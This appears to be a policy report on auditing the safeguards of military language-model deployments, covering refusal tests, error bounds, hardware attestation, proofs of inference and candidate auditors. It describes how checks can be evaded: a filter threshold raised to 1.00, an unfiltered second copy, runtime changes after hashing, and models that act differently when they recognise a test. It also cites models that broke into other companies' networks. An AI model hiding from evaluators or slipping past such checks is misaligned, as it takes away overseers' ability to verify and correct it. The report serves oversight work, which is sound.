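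The size of a change in the model's weights is a poor guide to its importance. Cao and his co-authors found that retraining on harmless data often weakened refusals, so even when a change looks routine, the auditor has to run the model and see what it does.

The greatest benefit of having the weights is probably that the auditor can run the model without any filters. Say the customer's service refuses or blocks 60 of 100 requests. The auditor runs the same weights with the same system prompt and settings but no filters, and the model refuses 35. The filters then probably account for the other 25. A supplier's on-off switch for filters would allow the same comparison, but the auditor would have to trust that the switch turned off the filters and changed nothing else.

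Suppliers resist handing over weights because a leak would be disastrous. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run any analysis on the weights but not copy them. Training records can reveal what the weights do not show plainly, such as which refusals the supplier meant to remove. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send requests did not.

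None of this shows that the weights on the auditor's desk are the ones answering soldiers' questions, which takes cryptographic or hardware proof.

### No violations in 300 requests

Suppose an auditor sends 300 independent test requests and finds no violations, meaning replies that the claimed safeguards should have stopped. As with a test that finds no refusals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which is three divided by the number of requests. This is the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate the auditor would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a violation. At a rate of 1%, a million similar requests from the customer would produce about 10,000 violations.

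| Independent requests with no violation | 95% upper bound | Violations possible in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A single violation in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the safeguard. It would be excellent for a filter against rude language, but not for one meant to stop help with nerve agents.

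The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, but auditors often take a few dozen questions and reword each one several times. If the 300 requests are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a question, the auditor has only 30 independent results and the upper bound rises to 9.5%.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. If the auditor drew them at random from the customer's traffic, the bound is on the share of all requests that end in a violation. If the auditor wrote 300 prohibited requests, it is on the share of prohibited requests the model complies with, and the test doesn't measure how often soldiers send such requests. An audit report that leaves out this distinction could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

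An outside auditor may be unable to obtain a random sample of real requests to a classified system. The auditor can invent questions about artillery or phone records, but cannot know whether they resemble analysts' real requests, which come with documents, abbreviations and standing instructions. The most practical solution is for someone with the right clearance to draw the sample and run the test inside the network, releasing only the counts. Outsiders would then have to trust whoever drew the sample.

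Random sampling also seldom finds rare requests. If one request in 10,000 asks for something the contract prohibits, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one. The auditor therefore needs two sets of requests, a random one to estimate the overall rate and a targeted one to test the safeguards against dangerous cases. A single score combining the two would measure neither the overall rate nor how well the safeguards work.

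### One moment and one access point

An audit is out of date as soon as someone changes the configuration, and auditors rarely have much time. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, although under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. However, if auditors test for longer before release, the supplier may change the model before customers receive it.

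Repeated cheap checks would help with this. The method from Chauvin and colleagues could run every hour inside a classified network and raise an alarm when the model changed, without anyone reading soldiers' prompts. It would not work everywhere, since the researchers found no suitable prompts for about a fifth of the commercial services they tested. It would also probably miss a new threshold on a weapons filter, because its short, meaningless prompts would never trigger the filter.

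A test also covers only the access point the auditor used. If the supplier gives the auditor an account on its own cloud while soldiers reach the model through a contractor's software on a classified network, the auditor would be testing a system that no soldier uses. The weights may be identical, but the contractor's software adds instructions and may have its own filters. The best test goes through the software the customer uses, with an ordinary user's account, and is repeated for each unit with different settings.

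A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Goyal and colleagues cite such "eval-aware" models as one reason to check whether audit evidence is genuine.

An auditor who can only send requests learns least about which safeguards were active. Even a blank reply does not prove that a filter was running. Logging is harder still to verify, because a system that keeps every message can give exactly the same replies as one that keeps none. The auditor of the mine-clearance school could report that the system had blocked 57 of 60 prohibited requests on 1 December, but could not confirm from the replies that filter 3 had blocked them or that anyone had kept a record.

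## Can an auditor prove which model and filters are running?

An auditor can find out which software produced a reply if the computer reports what it has loaded and the operator cannot forge the report. The method combines cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and secure hardware. In the invented example of the mine-clearance school, an auditor could use it to confirm that filter 3 was running on 1 December and to find its threshold, neither of which could be established from the replies alone.

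### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one word of a system prompt, or one of the billions of numbers in a set of weights, changes about half of the bits. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and finding a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. An auditor who keeps a model's hash can therefore recognise that exact model later without keeping a copy, and cannot work out the weights from the hash.

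Hashing alone does not hide an entry that has few possible values. An auditor who had only the hash of a filter's threshold could hash 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 1.00 and see which result matched. To prevent this, the supplier attaches a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveals that number only if it reveals the entry.

A digital signature shows who approved a file. The supplier computes it from the file's hash and a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. If someone later alters the file, the check fails. A supplier can sign a record of a customer's whole safeguard configuration this way and cannot plausibly deny having signed it, but the record can still be false. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) dismisses a signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

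Secure hardware provides evidence that does not depend on the supplier's word. It runs a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's administrator can neither read nor alter. When the program starts, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with its own key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a version for language models that needs two reports, one from an Intel processor and one from an Nvidia GPU, the type of chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. Certificates from Intel and Nvidia show that the signatures came from genuine chips.

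### One changed threshold

Suppose the auditor tests the school's system on 1 December and wants to know a week later whether the same configuration is still running. The supplier has written and signed a list of eight entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Tested on 1 December | Running on 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version 7 | Version 7 |
| System prompt | Version 2 | Version 2 |
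| Request filter | Filter 3 | Filter 3 |
| Request threshold | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Reply filter | Filter 4 | Filter 4 |
| Reply threshold | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reasoning setting | On | On |
| Logging | Every request | Every request |
| Hash of the whole list | 7f3a09… | c2d81e… |

A small launch program starts the system. It hashes the weights, prompt, filters and settings as it loads them, then combines those hashes into one hash for the whole list. The auditor has read the launch program's code and kept its hash, along with 7f3a09.

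On 8 December the auditor sends the school a fresh random number. The hardware returns a signed report containing that number, the hash of the launch program and the hash of the list. The signature shows that the report came from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that it isn't an old one. The launch program's hash is the right one, so the auditor can trust that the program hashed the list correctly. But the hash of the list is c2d81e, so the school is no longer running the configuration the auditor tested.

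The auditor cannot tell from the mismatch what changed, so she asks the school to disclose entries one at a time. This is possible if the launch program combines the hashes in a tree. The program hashes each of the eight entries, then hashes the results in pairs, which leaves four hashes, then two, then one. To prove that the threshold is now 1.00, the school reveals that entry, its random number and three neighbouring hashes. The auditor repeats the calculation up the tree and arrives at c2d81e. The other entries, including a system prompt that may be classified, stay secret.

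An administrator has evidently raised filter 3's threshold so high that the filter still runs but blocks nothing. The auditor learned this without reading any prompts, because nothing in the report depends on what the soldiers typed.

The same method can cover logging. If each stored record includes the hash of the one before it, deleting or editing a record breaks the chain. The launch program can check the chain and report only whether it is intact and how many records it contains. This would not show whether anyone had read the records.

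Hardware normally hashes a program when it starts, so later changes may go undetected. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that attestation has traditionally covered the state of the platform, but that some researchers have argued it must also cover what happens during operation. If the administrator could change the threshold from a control panel while the system ran, the report might still contain the same hash, 7f3a09. The launch program therefore has to reject such changes or compute a new hash after each one, and the auditor has to confirm this by reading its code closely.

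### What working systems have cost

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for the filter around an AI agent. Each attestation includes a hash of one request and its reply, which ties it to that exchange. When the team changed one line of the filter's code, the hash failed to match in all ten trials. The team also altered the reply in 100 trials and the attestation in another 100, and the checks caught every case. Filtering and replying took 25–38% longer than on an ordinary machine. Producing an attestation took about a tenth of a second.

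However, no language model ran inside the protected area. The agent used GPT-5.1 and one of the filters used Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, and both ran on other companies' servers. The attestation showed only that the program was written to call them, so the user still had to trust those companies to run the right model. For a military audit, the weights of the main model and any filter model would have to be inside the protected area.

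In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put the model inside a protected area and ran the whole audit there. The supplier sends its model and the auditor sends the test questions and scoring code, all encrypted so that only the protected area can decrypt them. The protected area runs the test, releases a single result and publishes a signed record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code. When a user later opens a session, the system loads a model only if its hash matches the record, so the user knows that the auditor tested this exact model.

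This would suit military tests well. EdgeRunner AI's private questions could be used to test a supplier's closed model without EdgeRunner seeing the weights or the supplier seeing the questions, so the supplier could not train its model on the answers.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters at 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Most of the difference arose because the secure hardware had no GPU. The protection itself only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that secure GPUs could reduce the total overhead to about five times.

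Newer hardware has beaten that estimate. Asad and Grunseid ran models of up to 397 billion parameters on Nvidia's B200 chips with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, the protection reduced output by 1–3%. With some standard software, the loss was 30–40%, which they attribute to settings an operator can fix. On the older H100 chip, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that replies took about 21–30% longer. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they did not test whether the protection can be broken or how long attestation takes. Even so, the slowdown no longer looks like a good reason to reject attestation in a data centre.

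Cloud companies already sell the hardware as "confidential computing". Google Cloud offers machines that combine protected AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs. It quotes a customer, Vertebrae, that needed signed attestation of both. Customers mostly buy it to hide their data from the cloud operator. An auditor would use the same signed reports to check what the customer or supplier was running.

### Proving a reply with mathematics

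Attestation requires trusting the chip maker. A cryptographic proof of inference avoids that by showing mathematically that a reply came from a particular set of weights. The supplier first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the weights, and then attaches a proof to each reply.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a supplier claims that grid *A* times grid *B* equals grid *C*. If each grid has *n* rows and columns, multiplying them the ordinary way takes about *n*³ steps. After the supplier has fixed *C*, the auditor picks a random list of numbers *r* and checks whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which takes only about *n*² steps. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number *p*, a wrong *C* passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*, or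 about one in two billion for a prime of about two billion. Practical systems extend such random checks to every step of the model, and some also hide the weights. But the supplier has to do a great deal of extra work to produce the proof.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove which model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it worked on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. One GPU proved about 110 tokens a second, and checking a proof took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only previous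 system to prove Maverick's output needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system for models that anyone can download. Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to cover the hidden parts of a commercial service too.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model with full results | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Cost of a proof | 72–94 times the normal GPU time | 41–50 times the normal running time | 450 seconds of GPU time |
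| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 111–500 MB | 8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended to |

The systems use different models and baselines, so the costs are only roughly comparable.

Nobody is likely to prove every reply on a busy network, because it would take too much GPU time. FlashProve takes about nine seconds of GPU time to prove the reply to a 1,024-token request, so a network with a million such requests a day would need about 108 GPUs running around the clock. Proving 300 random requests would take one GPU about 47 minutes. If all 300 proofs were valid, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of that day's replies came from the committed model. The supplier would have to record all the replies before learning which ones the auditor had picked.

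Other researchers save time by checking only random parts of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that records all the intermediate values of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small random selection. The earlier system zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a full proof on the same model. But the selection includes some of the model's weights, which a supplier of closed models would not want to reveal with each reply.

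Random checks can also miss small changes. If a share *s* of the computation is wrong, *k* random checks miss it with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ. Song's default settings are designed to catch a supplier that gets at least half of the computation wrong or chooses at least half of the tokens improperly. A supplier that stays just below those limits counts as compliant and passes. Lowering the limits to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as many checks. The default settings should detect a supplier that swaps in a cheaper model for a whole reply, but an auditor worried about one altered sentence in a targeting summary would want stricter limits.

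Full proofs have a different weakness. They usually replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that his version and the original model had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard test. For FlashProve, he reports a mismatch at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. A supplier would have to either serve the whole-number version to soldiers or admit that the proof covers a slightly different model from the one they use.

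These proofs also provide little evidence about filters. An auditor could not use a proof tied to the weights to distinguish Claude Fable 5 from Mythos 5, for example. FlashProve checks only one token per proof by default, according to Solberg, and a reply that a filter cuts short passes as a shorter reply. Song's design commits the supplier to a system prompt and sampling settings as well as weights, but an external filter model would need its own commitment. In principle, a supplier could prove a filter's score in the same way and reveal only whether the score was above the threshold.

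Checking a proof in Song's design also requires the request and the visible reply, so an auditor without clearance could check proofs only for their own test requests. Attestation is more practical on a classified network because it takes little compute, covers filters and settings, and exposes no prompts. Proofs of inference would be most useful as an occasional check on the weights if the auditor distrusted the chip maker.

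### What a valid proof leaves open

A filter can run exactly as listed and still work badly. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. Their system can prove that this filter ran, but they warn against presenting this as proof of safety. They also require the filter's code to be public, which lets a dishonest developer practise getting past it. A military supplier could keep the code secret if the auditor inspected it and vouched for its hash.

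A matching hash would also only partly address the Pentagon's fear of a subverted update. It would show that the update on the Pentagon's servers is the one its testers approved, but the testers might have missed a hidden behaviour.

Attestation also covers only the machine that produces it. The school could run the approved configuration on one server and an unfiltered copy on another, then send every auditor to the first. Its chat software could reject replies from any server without a valid attestation. This would catch mistakes but wouldn't stop an administrator who installed different software. Constantin reports that regulators might one day use proofs of inference to check that a company's chips were running approved models. To rule out a second copy that way, a regulator would need to know about all the chips.

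Encryption would be a stronger safeguard for closed models. As in the system that Schnabl and colleagues built, the supplier could deliver the weights encrypted and release the key only to hardware that attests to the approved list. The customer would never hold a readable copy, so it could not run the model without the filters unless it broke the hardware. This would enforce the approved list as well as check it, so the Pentagon would probably resist. By withholding a key, the supplier could stop a replacement server from starting during a war, which is close to the veto that Hegseth refused to accept.

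The customer's control of the building is a harder problem. Confidential computing usually protects a customer from the company that runs the computers, but in a government data centre the customer may run them itself and also be the party under audit. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large models, assumes an attacker controls the host machine's software but excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping a GPU. A defence ministry with its own engineers could attempt either. Researchers have broken secure hardware in laboratory attacks, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, cites several of them.

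Control can also be divided between a company and the government. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's AI cloud will run inside accredited data centres for US intelligence and defence customers. If company staff operate the machines and government guards control the doors, tampering might require both to cooperate. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which US agencies run customised open models on their own infrastructure and own the resulting weights. In that case, the agency would have to sign its own list, because no outside supplier would know what the final model contained.

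An air-gapped network doesn't prevent attestation, because someone can carry the random number in and the report out. But a security officer approving the report can't easily tell a genuine hash from a few hidden bytes of classified data, since both look random. It may be safest to check the report inside the network and release only whether it matched.

Edge devices are worse suited to all of these methods. A soldier or an enemy may have a drone or laptop for weeks, which is time enough to attack its chips, and the device may have no connection over which to receive a fresh random number. It could save signed reports and deliver them when it returned, but a lost drone would never deliver them. Jin and colleagues note that phones already have small protected areas for fingerprints and keys, but these are probably much too small for a large language model. A small device also can't produce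 mathematical proofs, because FlashProve needs a data-centre GPU and about 290 GB of memory besides the GPU's own. A unit could store its requests and replies and prove them later in a data centre, provided the device had run the same whole-number version of the model that the proof uses.

Every update changes the hash, even a harmless one. Fixing a typo in the system prompt would trigger the same alarm as disabling a filter, and a security patch to the hardware's firmware would change the attestation too. If every change needed a full audit, operators would either delay urgent fixes or learn to ignore mismatches. The supplier and auditor could approve some changes in advance by signing a rule such as "any request threshold up to 0.90". A new filter could go through the filter tests alone. New weights should go through all the tests again, even after minor retraining. The system that Schnabl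 and colleagues built could repeat the tests automatically and publish a new signed result, but a person would still have to decide whether the result was acceptable.

No public account appears to describe a military deployment that gives an outside auditor this kind of evidence. The nearest product may be Google's. Google Cloud says its air-gapped system is authorised for US government work at the Secret and Top Secret levels, and it promotes the wider product line with Nvidia's confidential computing. Nvidia says the combination can run Gemini while keeping prompts and fine-tuning data encrypted. That is meant to protect the customer's secrets, not to prove to someone else which filters are on. Google Cloud later announced a preview of the newest Gemini Flash models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips for connected customers, having already supported air-gapped ones. An air-gapped site that used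 confidential computing would have much of the necessary hardware, but it would still need a signed list of safeguards and an auditor with permission to see the report.

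## Who could carry out such an audit, and under what authority?

No US law appears to require audits of the safeguards on language models that the armed forces use. The nearest rules cover autonomous weapons and the hacking ability of new models, and most military chat and analysis tools fall outside both. An auditor would therefore need either the Pentagon's permission or a right of inspection that Congress created for another purpose.

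### What the existing rules require

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires weapons to be tested realistically and designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve most weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before the armed forces field them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase about human judgment has lacked a clear definition.

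A program that ranks targets for an officer would probably not need that senior approval, because the officer still decides whether to attack. The directive is also the Pentagon's own document, so the defence secretary can change it without congressional approval.

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 comes closer to covering language models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it already uses, and to set up a committee of senior officials to make policy on evaluating advanced AI. The framework could include a list of safeguards, but the Pentagon would be assessing itself.

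President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) set up a classified process for measuring how well new models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

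*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline but would not disclose its contents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later found it still unpublished. Developers may not learn much more than the public. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the government will share its assessments with them only "as appropriate" and that they have little means of challenging a decision.

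Even a published framework would be of limited use for auditing safeguards, because it measures what a model can do, not what one customer's version refuses, blocks and records. The official who rates new models also runs the NSA, which is itself a customer for them and reportedly uses Claude Mythos.

European and state laws mostly do not cover military use. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever the supplier or user is. The Act still covers a system sold for both civilian and military work, but not a version built only for an army.

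California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has no general military exemption. However, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, exempted most work under Pentagon contracts. Even without these exemptions, a state inspector would be unlikely to get access to a classified federal network, because the US Constitution sharply limits the states' power to regulate federal operations.

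### Nine candidates

| Candidate | Access to the system in use | Independence | Technical skill | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cleared staff | Where the Pentagon admits them | Low | Highest | Only what the contract gives |
| Pentagon's AI office | Wide | Low, because it buys the models | Good | Can set conditions for purchase |
| Operational test office | Wide | Moderate | Strong on weapons, short of staff | Must report on major weapons before full production |
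| Inspectors general | Wide, unless the secretary blocks an audit | High in law, less secure in practice | Would need specialists | Can subpoena documents |
| Government Accountability Office | Wide, but weaker on intelligence | High | Moderate | Right to agency records |
| Congressional committees | Briefings and documents | High, but partisan | Low | Subpoenas and budgets |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Usually before release only | Weakening | Good, but small | None |
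| UK AI Security Institute | None without an invitation | High towards the Pentagon | High | None in the US |
| Private auditor with clearances | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who pays | Varies | None of its own |

No candidate is strong in every column, and the ones with the most legal power tend to know the least about language models.

### Inside the Pentagon

The supplier's cleared staff understand the model best, but the Pentagon supervises them and their employer wants to keep the contract.

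The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office arranged the four agreements of July 2025. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that its reporter asked a defence official whether anyone had vetted the four suppliers' models beforehand. The official replied that the department "will assess" risks during the prototype work and was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle", but declined to say more. The future tense suggests that most of the vetting was still to come.

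Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the AI office's predecessor, said the official should have promised to work with the companies on testing. He also wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their models' weights, which would let it do far more than query a finished product. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights, and the other three companies did not respond. The Pentagon has since done at least some testing, including of each new version of Claude, but has not published the results.

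The operational test office is better placed to disagree with the people who buy equipment. Congress created it in the 1980s to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, and its director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. But the Pentagon cut the office's staff by about half in 2025, and the Arms Control Association reports that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Its strongest legal power is over major weapons programmes, which can't go into full production until it has reported on them. A chat tool bought through a prototype agreement probably doesn't count as a major weapons programme.

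### Watchdogs with a right of access

The Pentagon's inspector general can demand the department's records and subpoena documents from its contractors. The NSA has its own inspector general. By law, the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing operational plans or intelligence matters, but must then explain the decision to Congress. The president can also remove the inspector general. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

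The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so neither the secretary nor the supplier can dismiss its head. It has cleared staff and a legal right to federal agencies' records, though that right is weaker for intelligence activities. The law normally requires large prototype agreements to let GAO examine the companies' records too, but the Pentagon can waive this requirement. GAO routinely publishes unclassified versions of its classified reports. It would still need engineers who could read a launch program's code or design a test of what a model refuses to do.

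Congressional committees can issue subpoenas and withhold money, which gives them more leverage than any auditor. Individual members have much less leverage. In letters dated 25 March 2026, Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators asked AI suppliers, including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI, nine questions (Senator Warner's office, 2026). They asked which models the Pentagon had received and on which networks, and what testing, monitoring and "auditability" the suppliers guaranteed through contracts or technical controls.

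Two of the questions directly address the problem with cleared staff. The senators asked whether an engineer with a clearance had any way to warn uncleared company leaders of possible misuse. They also asked when a supplier would tell Congress about unlawful use, and whether a contract prevented it from doing so. Full answers would have told an auditor much of what they need to know before starting, but a letter cannot compel a reply. A subpoena could, though it would normally need support from the committee's majority party.

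### Testing institutes and private auditors

The US government's specialists in testing language models work at a small centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), its agreements with developers are voluntary and focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. Tests at that stage can measure a model's capabilities, but the filters and system prompt for a military customer may not exist yet.

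The centre has also become less independent. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there. Some people think the change could bring the centre more influence and money, and it may, but an auditor of the Pentagon should not answer to an office that works directly for the president, who commands the armed forces.

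CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. The British institute could probably design a better test than most of the candidates in the table. But it has no authority over American networks, and the Pentagon is unlikely to show a foreign government which filters have been removed for American analysts. The institute would be better suited to auditing Britain's forces, although it would then be one part of the government checking another.

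A private auditor can bring skills that the watchdogs lack. However, an American company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor its clearance for secret work. The Pentagon could therefore pick its own auditors by deciding which companies to sponsor.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The proposal addresses the June executive order, under which the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Several of these centres would have a conflict of interest in auditing the Pentagon's own safeguards, because they rely on the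 Pentagon for funding.

The most credible arrangement available now would probably combine GAO's legal access with engineers from a research centre. GAO would choose the questions, hold the contract and write the report, so the engineers would not have to criticise the department themselves.

### Should suppliers assess their own products?

The July 2025 agreements instead relied on the suppliers' expertise, asking them to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, whose objection the AI Now Institute reproduced, argues that a company that reports a serious danger in its product may lose the sale, and that the public has no way to tell whether a reassuring forecast is honest. Decisions about acceptable risk in war can also lead to deaths, and she thinks that letting AI laboratories make them takes those decisions away from institutions that answer to voters.

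Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. As an example of the danger, she cited xAI's Grok praising Adolf Hitler in 2025, which she attributed to a change xAI's own team had made to the system prompt. Assessing the weights would not have revealed the cause, nor would any test that ended before the change.

The standard reply, which appears in the contracts, is that the laboratories have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next generation of models. Much of this is true. The laboratories see new models months before anyone else, know which examples went into safety training, and can afford far more testing than a centre with $10 million a year. Khlaaf supports her case with recent incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks. OpenAI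 and Anthropic disclosed those incidents themselves, so self-reporting does sometimes reveal bad news.

But the argument from skill is much stronger for forecasting than for auditing. Predicting what next year's model might help a terrorist do takes rare expertise and access to unreleased work, while checking that a filter runs at a threshold of 0.90 takes a signed hardware report and an engineer who understands it. The argument from access can fail altogether, because Anthropic, for example, cannot see how the Pentagon has configured Claude after delivery.

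Shanahan proposed combining the companies' own test results with government tests, which would use the suppliers' knowledge without giving them the final say. But Khlaaf's argument about incentives also applies to the Pentagon. An office that has asked a supplier for fewer refusals has little reason to check carefully whether any of the removed refusals should have been kept, so replacing the supplier's self-assessment with the customer's would still leave a conflict of interest.

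### What the defence bill would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill, finished in June, would strengthen oversight mainly inside the Pentagon. It would put the directive's review process into law, so a defence secretary could not drop it alone, and would have the operational test office check that the systems work against a realistic enemy. Each system would need a way for an operator to stop it and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

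An auditor could use those records to check things that a language model's own logs cannot show, such as whether an analyst's list of addresses became a list of targets. To make that possible, the rule would have to cover the software that supplies data to a weapon as well as the weapon itself.

The committee's version would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Giovanni Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that it would require the Pentagon to review and verify AI models and assess their effect on privacy. The House Armed Services Committee drafted a bill with its own programme for reporting AI incidents and a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models. Faster deployment would leave less time for tests, unless the framework let an updated model skip only the tests that the update could not affect.

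Congress had not enacted the bill by early December. The 8 December version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes sections on the operational test office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports, and an alternative route for testing some equipment. If the office examined language models and the public could read its annual reports, those reports would be an obvious place for a short statement on safeguards.

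### Two precedents for checking secret systems

The US government already has outsiders check commercial clouds before agencies put official data on them. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, an assessor, usually paid by the cloud company, tests the service against a published list of security controls. An official reads the full report and decides whether to authorise the service. The public can see which services are authorised but not the weaknesses the assessor found. The Pentagon has a stricter process for clouds that hold secret data.

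Liu's proposal copies this division of labour, with a research centre as the assessor and cleared officials making the final decision. This arrangement would suit a list of safeguards quite well, since many of the entries are settings that an assessor can inspect.

The comparison with cloud authorisation fails because the officials have different incentives. An agency that authorises a cloud wants good security because its own data would leak without it. A military customer may have asked the supplier to remove a filter, and would be content with a report that the filter was gone. If the auditor is meant to reassure the public or Congress, someone outside the department has to receive the findings. Cloud security controls are also easier to judge than a filter's accuracy.

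Arms-control inspectors have worked for parties with opposed interests. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases until 2020. They could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. In the 1990s the two countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency began developing a detector for sealed containers of plutonium. It would measure the contents in detail but show the inspector only a red or green light. Checking an attestation inside a classified network and releasing only "match" or "no match" follows the same principle.

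The inspectors had to trust that the plutonium's owner had not rigged the detector to show green, and the owner had to trust that it would not leak secrets. Both sides needed to examine its design before either could rely on it. In an audit of a language model, both sides would also need to examine the program that hashes the filters and settings.

Missiles are much easier to account for than software. A missile takes months to build and is hard to hide from satellites, but an administrator can copy a model in minutes, and an inspector who checked the declared copy might never learn of another. The treaty was also a bargain in which each country admitted inspectors in return for the right to send its own. A domestic auditor has nothing similar to offer the Pentagon, so Congress would probably have to make audits a condition of funding.

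### What an auditor could publish

Both precedents suggest that the public report should be a short form with questions set in advance. For the hypothetical mine-clearance school, an auditor with a security clearance could publish the findings in the middle column and keep the rest secret.

| Question | Public finding for 1 December | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model the version that the auditor tested? | Yes | The weights |
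| Has the supplier reduced its trained refusals? | Yes, on mines and explosives | The training examples |
| Is a filter checking requests? | Yes | The threshold and the filter's code |
| Is a filter checking replies? | Yes | The threshold and the filter's code |
| How many prohibited test requests did the system stop? | 57 of 60 | The wording of the requests |
| Does the system log every request? | Yes | The logs |
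| Does anyone review flagged requests? | Could not check | – |
| Can the supplier see how people use the model? | Flagged cases only, through cleared staff | Names and locations |
| Has the configuration changed since the last audit? | Yes, once | The details of the change |

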